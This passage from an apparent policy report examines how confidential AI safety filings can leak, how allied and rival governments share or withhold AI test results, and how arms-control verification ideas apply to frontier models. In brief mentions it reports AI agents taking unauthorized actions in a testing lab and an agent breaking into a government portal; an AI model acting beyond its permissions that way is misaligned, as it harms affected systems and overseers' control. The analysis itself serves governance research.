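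More than 40 megabytes of the stolen material later appeared on the dark web, and journalists and academics received copies from anonymous email accounts. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, reports that the files showed the vaccine's active ingredient, mRNA, was about 78 percent intact in clinical trial batches but only about 55 percent intact in proposed commercial batches. The agency raised two "major objections" with Pfizer. According to a November 25 email, the latest batches were back to around 70–75 percent, and the agency authorized the vaccine on December 21.

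EMA first said the thieves had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it. It later explained that the individual emails were authentic, but the thieves had combined messages from different users, taken screenshots of several mailboxes and added titles. This sounds more like misleading editing than forgery.

### Earnings reports

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system where listed companies file their financial reports. A company can first submit a test filing to check that the system will accept it, and the test often contains the real figures. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* that hackers copied thousands of these filings to a server in Lithuania between May and October 2016.

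Traders then used the figures before the public saw them. In one case described in the indictment, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the hackers stole it six minutes later. Between 3:42 and 3:59, a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced its results at 4:02, and by the next day the trader had made more than $270,000. The SEC alleged that the group traded ahead of at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million. Two men accused of making nearly $2 million of that later settled for a combined $425,000, according to Law360's *U.S. SECURITIES AND EXCHANGE COMMISSION v. IEREMENKO et al* (2019).

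The traders left records that investigators could follow. Clayton (2019), then the SEC's chairman, said that investigating possible illicit trading was one of the agency's main efforts after the intrusion. An intelligence agency that read a Model Report would leave no trading records.

### Chemical plants' security plans

The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran an online portal that more closely resembled an AI regulator's archive, because companies used it to describe their own weaknesses. Chemical plants submitted lists of the dangerous substances they held, analyses of their vulnerabilities and their security plans. They also sent personal details of employees and visitors so the government could check these people for links to terrorism.

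In January 2024 an intruder broke into the portal's remote-access device and installed software for running commands on it. CISA (2024) told the companies that it had found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond that device or copied any data. The files at risk dated from June 2007 to July 2023. CISA still held them in January 2024, although the program's legal authority had expired six months earlier and CISA could no longer require new submissions.

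The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says that the outlet's reporters broke the story in March, three months before CISA confirmed that the intruder might have seen companies' data. The public learned more when Grassley (2025), a senator investigating the breach, published a notice to Congress marked "For Official Use Only". According to the notice, the portal held the details of 506,191 people, and CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence", partly because the "antiquated" system showed it little of what the intruder had done.

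The notice came two months before CISA's letter to the companies, so the agency may have become more confident in the meantime. But the notice also disclosed that CISA had found copies of the encryption keys inside the system, though it believed the intruder couldn't see them. In the letter, CISA told companies only that the keys were hidden.

### Courts, legislatures and records requests

Grassley's letter made a restricted document available to any foreign government without a hacker or a disloyal official. California's lawmakers could expose AI incident reports in the same way, since SB 53 lets state officials send them to the Legislature. Records requests can also produce documents, as they did in Australia after the Medicare breach. However, the EU's access law has broad exceptions, and California exempts its AI filings from these requests altogether.

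A lawsuit can expose more than a records request because it applies to the company's own files. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Sending a record to a regulator in confidence doesn't by itself protect the developer's copy from such demands. Judges usually let companies keep trade secrets under seal, but much of what the parties use as evidence becomes public. For example, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put private emails between the company's founders into public court filings.

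A foreign authority can also seek evidence through an American court. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal judge may order a person or company in the judge's district to provide evidence for a case before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the European Commission counted as a tribunal when it decided competition cases. AMD had complained to the Commission about Intel and wanted Intel's documents for use in the Commission's proceedings.

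The Commission might argue that its AI Act investigations qualify too, though it can already fine developers that withhold documents. The law does not exclude rival states, but judges have wide discretion. In AMD's case, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the documents, and a lower court eventually refused to order Intel to hand them over.

### Officials and employees who talk

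Officials who talk to reporters usually reveal a detail rather than hand over a document. After the October attack, for example, the Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the hackers had used AI tools, but an unnamed EU official told Politico which tool.

Readers abroad may also struggle to distinguish a leak from an authorized briefing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), an exclusive published in October, covered incidents that Anthropic had reported involving government systems. A story like that can come from an official breaking the rules or from one following instructions, and in the second case a rival government should ask why officials wanted it published.

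A developer's employees may know about incidents that no regulator has heard of. There is no well-known case of an employee taking an AI safety filing to a foreign government, but a whistleblower's evidence has reached foreign legislatures before. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*. That autumn she testified to the British and European parliaments as well as the US Senate.

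American law gives much less protection to an employee who goes directly to a foreign government. Federal law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to an American official to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not mention foreign officials. A person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Contracts can also discourage reporting, and in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements with its staff did so illegally.

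Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. It is doubtful how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco fired by an American employer.

### Why leaks seldom reassure

A leaker chooses what to release. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have 100 internal safety memos, and five of the careful developer's memos are alarming, compared with 40 of the careless developer's. If someone sends a foreign government five alarming memos, they could have come from either developer. The government learns about five real problems but not whether the developer is careful.

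Five memos drawn at random would be much better evidence than five chosen by a leaker, who can pick the worst or the best. All five would be alarming in about one in 114 random draws from the careless developer's files, but in only about one in 75 million from the careful developer's. The European code calls for random samples of test results in a Model Report.

A leak may also reveal a problem but not its solution. *The BMJ* could not establish from the leaked vaccine files how Pfizer had satisfied the regulators. Canada's health department later told the journal that Pfizer had changed its manufacturing processes and that the European, American and Canadian agencies no longer had any concern. Readers had to trust the agencies on this, and all three still refused to say what level of intact mRNA they required.

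Outsiders also can't easily check whether someone has altered leaked documents. In a note on the vaccine leak published by the Dutch Ministry of Health, an analyst wrote that EMA had reportedly refused to show journalists proof of the manipulation, citing the police investigation. The analyst discussed the thieves' motives only on the assumption that they had manipulated the files. A regulator could settle doubts about authenticity by publishing the originals, but that would disclose the confidential material in full.

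A government that steals a filing itself knows that no middleman has edited it. It still can't tell whether the developer told the regulator everything, or whether the regulator planted a false document. If the filing is reassuring, the spy agency may also be unable to show it to skeptical politicians without revealing how it was stolen.

Stolen technical details keep their value because the recipient can test them. Traders who bought stolen earnings reports found out within minutes whether the figures were right, and a state that obtained a new training method could try it. But the state could not similarly test a developer's private assurance that it would stop training a dangerous model. A stolen Model Report would therefore probably help a rival build AI more than it would calm the rival's fears. A very large leak that matched the developer's public statements might be an exception, but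 thieves rarely have a reason to release such material.

### China's rule on software flaws

A regulator's own government may also want to use a filing, and it can get one without stealing it. The best-documented basis for this concern is a regulation that the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries issued in July 2021. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report newly discovered security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw while hackers can still exploit it.

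According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), China's industry ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and the national computer emergency team. The emergency team passes them to its partners, including a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. Another partner is a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem.

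This shows that intelligence officers have access to the reports, but the evidence that they use them for hacking is less direct. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future studied a separate database run by the Ministry of State Security. It concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws so that its hackers could use them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hacking groups based in China were using more flaws that were previously unknown, and called the increase a likely result of the new rule. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

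They also found that the emergency team's database had published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told them it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but not hearing about those that others had found.

The system may also have a defensive purpose. If Chinese security companies can read the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can block attacks before a fix is available. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the rule had stopped Chinese researchers from telling foreign companies about flaws. Records from Apple, Microsoft, VMware, F5 and Red Hat showed a smaller and less consistent effect than expected. This weakens the claim that China is withholding its discoveries, but does not show whether spies read the reports first.

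The fear also applies to Washington. After an internal government review, American agencies can keep some of the flaws they find for their own hacking. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign governments, would use an incident report about a Chinese model against China.

AI filings differ from reports of software flaws. There is no public evidence that the Cyberspace Administration of China gives its AI registration files to intelligence agencies, and a list of blocked keywords would be little use to a hacker. An incident report that contains the exact input that defeated a model's safeguards is much closer to a software flaw report, and regulators in Europe and the United States are more likely to hold one.

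### What will developers put in writing?

A developer deciding how frankly to write a filing has to consider everyone who might eventually read it. Suppose, for illustration, that each authority's copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. If one authority keeps the filing for two years, the chance of a leak is about 4 percent. If five authorities keep it for ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Governments that want to share filings more widely should therefore expect developers to write more guardedly, unless each recipient deletes its copy promptly.

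Developers risk fines if they leave out bad news that the law requires them to report, but they can describe a problem in general terms, show officials a document without handing it over, or explain the details by phone. These practices make the details harder to steal, but they also leave less on file for the next official or for an allied government with permission to read it.

Leaks probably do the most to discourage voluntary disclosures. The test filings that hackers stole from the SEC were optional, so a company that skipped them left less to steal. For an AI developer, the equivalents are reports of near misses and early theories about what went wrong, which the law often doesn't require.

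Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The concern is plausible, but the same control would let a company withhold embarrassing findings.

Companies that operate in both the United States and China may face penalties whether or not they report software flaws to the Chinese government, so their lawyers have good reason to keep such reports short. The law firm Linklaters warns that US export rules can require a license to disclose a flaw, while China requires a report within two days. In 2021 China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, apparently because an employee reported a serious flaw in the widely used Log4j software to its maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

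Companies kept filing after the earlier breaches. Drug makers still send their manufacturing data to EMA, and listed companies still use EDGAR, because they can't sell medicines in the EU or shares to the American public otherwise. AI developers that want European customers have much the same reason to file the documents the AI Act requires. They have no such reason to report near misses voluntarily, so they will probably do so only if they trust the regulator to keep the reports secret.

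## What do allied governments share, and how do excluded states see it?

A government on good terms with a developer's home state can ask for information that a rival would have to infer or steal. America's allies mostly exchange methods for testing models and some of the results. None of their public arrangements requires members to share incident reports or developers' confidential filings. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, it took five months for an EU agency to get access.

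| Channel | Members | What they exchange | Duty to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Test methods and results, mostly on released models | None |
| British and American AI institutes | UK, US | Test methods and results, including on some unreleased models | None known |
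| Five Eyes intelligence partnership | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Intelligence; joint advice on securing AI | For intercepted communications, with exceptions |
| Paris Call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, UK | Test findings that aren't sensitive; possibly warnings of incidents | Political promise only |

### The network of institutes

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It still had the same ten members when it changed its name a year later, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Office represents the EU in the network.

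*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the Government of Canada, includes the members' mission statement, in which they plan to share the most relevant results of their research "as appropriate". Each member decides what is relevant and appropriate, so a member could withhold an alarming result without breaking a promise.

The joint tests have been mainly about method. In early 2025, members of the network tested two available models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked elsewhere. The languages included Mandarin and Telugu, though neither China nor India belongs to the network. That July, members reported on a third exercise, which tested whether AI agents would leak private data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The European Commission took part in both exercises. Officials learned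 how much a result can change with the translation or the software around the model, which helps them read a developer's test scores more critically, but they didn't learn what any developer had told a regulator.

### Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain and the United States have gone further by testing models together. Their institutes signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024. Late that year they examined an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published reports on both. In July 2026 they jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

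This cooperation depends on the developer's consent and both governments' continued goodwill. Britain uses memoranda of understanding for commitments that aren't legally binding, so either institute could stop cooperating without breaking the law.

The EU and Britain are not widely known to have tested unreleased models together. The AI Office may also be unable to give the British institute the filings it receives from companies, because Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows sharing only with foreign regulators. The EU and Britain mostly meet in the network, where neither has to share confidential information with the other.

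### Intelligence partnerships

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, which the two governments declassified in 2010. Under the agreement, they share intelligence from foreign communications unless one side asks for an exception. If American spies intercepted a message about an accident at a Chinese AI laboratory, the British government might learn of it sooner this way than through any AI body.

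That rule doesn't cover reports companies send to regulators. The partners' cybersecurity agencies have published joint advice on protecting AI systems, but outsiders can't tell how much they exchange in secret about particular models. In the one good test so far, Australia, which belongs to both Five Eyes and the institutes' network, apparently learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal not from its partners but through an email the company sent to a public inbox.

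### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies on both lists. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

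The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results and risk assessments. This would help excluded states too, although each signatory decides what counts as sensitive.

The wording on incidents is weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and loss of control, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. If a British official heard about an incident that threatened Norway, the declaration would be a good reason to call Oslo, but it doesn't require the call or provide a secure line for it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, which is a fair criticism of its wording on incidents.

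Friendly governments don't all join the same groups. On September 21, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France, which hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later, was not among them.

### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model to Project Glasswing, a small group made up mostly of American companies, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

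Britain's AI Security Institute also got access. According to Tech Policy Press, the institute published its results within six days of the announcement, and the British government wrote to business leaders about the increased danger of cyberattacks two days later. Every other government, including China's, could read the results, which showed that Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

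Germany's cybersecurity agency gained some insight into how Mythos worked from talks with Anthropic but had no chance to test it, The Decoder reported. The Dutch agency said the real effect of the flaws Mythos had found was hard to verify "without technical details", according to Gizmodo. A briefing has the same weakness as a published summary, because its recipients must trust whoever prepared it.

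Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on. The Next Web reported that no European institution could see the findings at that point.

In May, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had been asking Anthropic for access to its most advanced cyber model for weeks without success, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Anthropic also declined an invitation to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Regnier as promising that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed". Meanwhile, OpenAI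 was offering the Commission its own cyber model, which made Anthropic's refusal look more like a choice than a necessity.

Commission officials planned a May 28 trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic in person for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep its access secure.

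### The June cutoff

On June 12, before ENISA had received anything, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the newer Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Officials feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide in response, Fortune reported.

The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). As worded, it would also have covered British government testers. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and on June 30 the company announced that the US government had relaxed the controls. Fortune reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

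Allied politicians were alarmed mostly about losing a tool. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), the British member of parliament Al Carns says that hospitals, companies and researchers suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could cut it off. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. That would make these countries less dependent on American models, but it wouldn't give them the results of American developers' safety tests.

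ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, about three months after the offer (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)), and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not yet access (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026)). The regulator is the AI Office, a separate body, so ENISA's access helps Europe find software flaws more than it helps the regulator check Anthropic's claims.

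Even Britain lost its privileged position when Anthropic excluded the AI Security Institute from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time it had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In August the institute had reported that both companies' agents took unauthorized actions in its laboratory, but it is unclear whether that affected Anthropic's decision.

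CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that the EU had to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, and called for an AI Office that can evaluate models' hacking skills itself. Europe's problem in this case was getting access to the model, though more testers would help. The Commission can now require access to models covered by the AI Act. Britain has no such power, although it had better testers and got access earlier.

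### China's request and China's complaint

A representative of a Chinese think tank also asked Anthropic for Mythos, at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organization. Anthropic refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a *New York Times* story, reports that the request alarmed the White House and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

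China's request could have been defensive, since Chinese banks run much of the same software as European ones and the Chinese government had as much reason as the Dutch to wonder what Mythos had found. It could also have been an attempt to obtain a powerful hacking tool. If Anthropic had given China the means to check its own systems, China could have used the same means to attack other people's. This was less of a worry with ENISA.

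Chinese leaders complained about closed groups long before Mythos. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed "forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. China was invited to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, and signed its declaration that November. The network of AI safety institutes started a year later without China.

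In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. At the same time, China issued an action plan calling for countries to share information about threats from AI.

Chinese AI safety scholars tend to describe the problem in milder terms. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued in February 2025 that worsening US-China relations were hindering cooperation on managing AI risks. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, has criticized Americans who assume that China doesn't care about safety and use this as an excuse to do less themselves.

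The official complaint would be more persuasive if China shared more. The Cyberspace Administration publishes no test results, and Chinese law makes it risky for a company to answer a foreign regulator's questions. A body in Shanghai could admit more countries as members while sharing very little information with them. China could make its offer more credible by publishing safety findings about Chinese models that other governments don't already have.

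### India and Brazil

India belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the Paris Call. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. A government with those concerns may care less about a confidential Model Report than about being able to use the model.

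But India is willing to join American-led groups. At the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, it joined Pax Silica, an alliance for secure chip supply chains. Nolan describes the alliance's explicit aim as countering Chinese AI development. At the same summit, participants discussed a coalition of "middle powers" that would depend on neither Washington nor Beijing. India may simply want to join as many groups as possible, which is a sensible policy for a country that can't predict which one will matter.

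Brazil has put more weight on the United Nations. When it hosted the BRICS group of large emerging economies in July 2025, the leaders issued a joint statement, also endorsed by India and China, that placed the UN at the center of global AI governance. A UN forum would include every country, but almost 200 governments could not be relied on to keep a developer's secrets. A UN body would therefore be better suited to publishing warnings than to circulating confidential filings.

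### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The US and Chinese governments held one official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round is known to have taken place in 2025. In October 2025, President Xi mentioned AI as a promising area for cooperation when he met President Trump in South Korea.

The talks resumed in 2026. The two governments agreed on a new round at a summit in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). At a meeting with Chinese officials in New York on September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

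China's commerce ministry then announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The leaders signed no formal AI agreement when Xi visited Washington that week (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But on September 26 both governments issued statements saying they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

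Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trade officials have led the talks so far, and they don't routinely receive developers' incident reports. An American warning would therefore have to pass from a company to one part of the government and then to another before it reached Beijing.

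Some people already want the talks to cover more than accidents. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, for example, suggested in the Chinese news outlet Caixin on November 24 that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The November dialogue had not yet taken place when he wrote, and it is unclear whether it ever did.

On paper, the United States has now promised China a channel for incident warnings that is about as specific as anything in the Paris Call, which it didn't sign. A rival can therefore be outside every allied group and still receive a warning, though China won't necessarily learn more than Britain, which has many informal ways to ask.

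### Two readings of a closed group

Supporters of sharing only among allies argue that trust has to be built among a few governments first. If each government's copy of a filing again had a 2 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent with ten governments and about 98 percent with the UN's 193 members. A leak could help attackers, because the details that would prove a model like Mythos is dangerous are often the ones they need.

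To Beijing, the same group can look like a coalition seeking an advantage. Its members learn about weaknesses first and can repair their own systems, or attack someone else's, while outsiders remain exposed. American statements have encouraged this view. In April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted the US government and "the governments of all our allies" to use the company's technology to defend Ukraine and Taiwan, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. China regards Taiwan as its own territory. In Chow's article, former American officials recommend the safety talks partly as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing another reason for suspicion.

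The institutes' network fits the first reading fairly well, since it has published its joint testing methods and its members include Kenya and Singapore, which are not American treaty allies. Mythos fits neither reading neatly. Britain published its main results, which a coalition hoarding knowledge would be unlikely to do. The June order shut out allies as well as rivals, so it looks more like one government controlling an American product than an alliance protecting its members.

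Better evidence would come from comparing how long developers such as Anthropic take to report serious flaws in Chinese-made equipment and in American or European equipment. Consistently slower reporting for the Chinese equipment would support the suspicion that the insiders are seeking an advantage, although part of the delay could be innocent. Chinese intelligence officers can see the flaw reports that companies must file in China, so a careful developer might wait until a repair was ready. Security would not be a good reason to keep withholding the report after that.

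Admission rules would also help show whether a group excludes states to prevent leaks or to favor allies. A group mainly worried about leaks should publish its security requirements, admit a neutral country that meets them and turn away an ally that doesn't. None of the groups in the table is known to have refused an ally for failing to keep secrets. This is weak evidence of favoritism, because the institutes' network and the Paris Call have so far shared few secrets with their members.

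## Can a disclosure reassure a rival without informing it?

Governments share secrets with allies partly because they don't expect an ally to use them in a conflict. A rival might, so anyone who wants to reassure a rival has to consider what else it would learn from the disclosure. Arms-control negotiators have faced this problem for about a century.

### Why adversaries rarely limit their weapons

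*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states pay for arms races, even when an agreement would leave both sides better off, because the agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough for one side to catch the other cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain by attacking or building up its own forces.

How much it must reveal depends on the temptation to cheat. Leaving out the discount on future gains, their condition for a deal that a state won't secretly break is

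[p + (1 − p) × t] × s ≥ p × g − k.

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt to build a weapon succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The deal is worth s more to the two sides together than its collapse would be. Having the weapon is worth g more to the cheater than getting caught, and each attempt costs k. If p is 10 percent, s is 20, g is 100 and k is 2, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt. If g were 200, it would need at least an 89 percent chance.

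The monitored state also has a limit. A deal is possible only if

least disclosure that reassures ≤ most disclosure the discloser can tolerate.

Suppose the state can safely allow enough access for at most a 50 percent chance of detection. If the weapon is worth 100, any chance of detection between 33 and 50 percent satisfies both sides, but if it is worth 200, none does.

A state usually can't reassure a rival without informing it when it keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing it needs to show. In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programs also protected him, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq blocked inspectors from the most sensitive sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

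The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that their own side couldn't accept them. They settled on a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

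Even a sophisticated sensor is useless if neither side wants a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts willingness to make a deal before any question of verification. Washington and Beijing showed a little willingness on AI in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for incident warnings.

### How AI differs from missiles

The two governments have not agreed on a limit for frontier AI, so a disclosure cannot verify compliance with one. The disclosure can only change the rival's estimate of the danger, but the developer still has to stay within the same range.

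Two properties of AI make it harder to reassure a rival without informing it. *Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe (2023), examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their ideas to AI. Inspectors have to see more when military use is hard to tell from civilian use, and they come across more secrets when the technology is closely integrated with other systems. AI has both problems, because the same model can serve a bank and an army. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that limits on developing superintelligence could work even with imperfect verification.

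The problem is worse for military systems, because the most important evidence may also show how to defeat the weapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still argues for talks, though it accepts that agreements without credible verification may do little for anyone's security. Civilian safety documents are easier to share because some of what they contain, such as who can stop a release, is unrelated to how to build the model.

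### Six kinds of information

The ratings in this table are the author's judgment. The author assumed that the document is truthful and concerns a leading model, and that the rival cannot visit the developer to check it.

| Information | How much it reassures | How much it gives away | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance description | A little | Very little | None needed |
| Evaluation score | Some if low; a high score may alarm | A lot if high | Whether the model crossed a stated threshold |
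| Evaluation method | Some | Some | The procedure without the test questions |
| Incident account | Some | Little to a lot, depending on detail | The events without the inputs that caused them |
| Compute figure | A lot if someone can verify it | A lot | Whether the total is below an agreed ceiling |
| Security measures | Some | A lot | An outside tester's verdict |

A company can describe who has the power to halt a release, and what would make them do it, without helping anyone build a model. But such rules are easy to write, and several American companies have already weakened their promises to pause. A record of sacrifices for safety, such as Z.ai's decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 over cyber risk, would be more convincing.

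A low score on a hard test of weapons knowledge can reassure a rival if the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, but a high score shows the rival how far ahead the developer is. The developer can hide its lead by publishing only whether the model crossed a threshold, but this may be less reassuring because the developer usually chose the threshold.

A rival that knows the evaluation method can judge whether the test was serious and run it on its own models. That could make the rival's models safer, which the discloser should want. Sharing the test questions is the dangerous part, because a set of automatically graded hacking exercises is also good material for training a model to hack.

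An incident account is fairly believable because it embarrasses the company. Such an account can be detailed without explaining how to carry out an attack, as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows. That report reassured governments less than it might have because OpenAI had limited what the investigators could examine.

Disclosing how much computing power a developer used would address the fear that a rival has secretly begun a much larger training run, but it would also help another state plan its own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of safety-relevant information too commercially sensitive to publish.

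Security measures are the hardest case, because the government that most wants to know whether model weights are secure may also be the most likely to steal them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that inspectors certifying a data center's computing power might accidentally learn about its security systems.

Edited incident accounts are probably the best way to reassure a rival without revealing too much. The rival can learn something from them that it would struggle to learn otherwise, and the developer can remove most of the dangerous detail without making the account meaningless.

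### What confidential filing changes

When a developer sends a document only to a regulator, a rival can learn less from it about the model's safety and about how to build the model. The rival's view then depends on what the regulator says and whether the rival believes the regulator.

Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer is careful. An honest regulator would approve 95 percent of careful developers and 10 percent of careless ones, so its approval should raise the rival's estimate to about 90 percent. But if the rival thinks there is an even chance that the regulator approves every developer to protect a national industry, the same approval should raise the estimate only to 64 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a Chinese official might learn little from a Californian agency's approval of a Californian company.

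The EU's AI Office would be a more believable judge of American and Chinese companies because it belongs to neither country. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that sees everything but tells the other side only whether the monitored state is complying. Each state has to trust that the third party will report cheating and keep spies out of its files. American intelligence officers reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq to gather information for the United States. Chinese officials could doubt that the Office would publish bad news about an American company during a trade dispute, and American officials could cite the October 2026 attack on the Commission's systems as a reason to doubt that it can protect its files.

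The AI Office would also have to announce a verdict. So far, outsiders have seen only its questions.

### Summaries, redactions and delays

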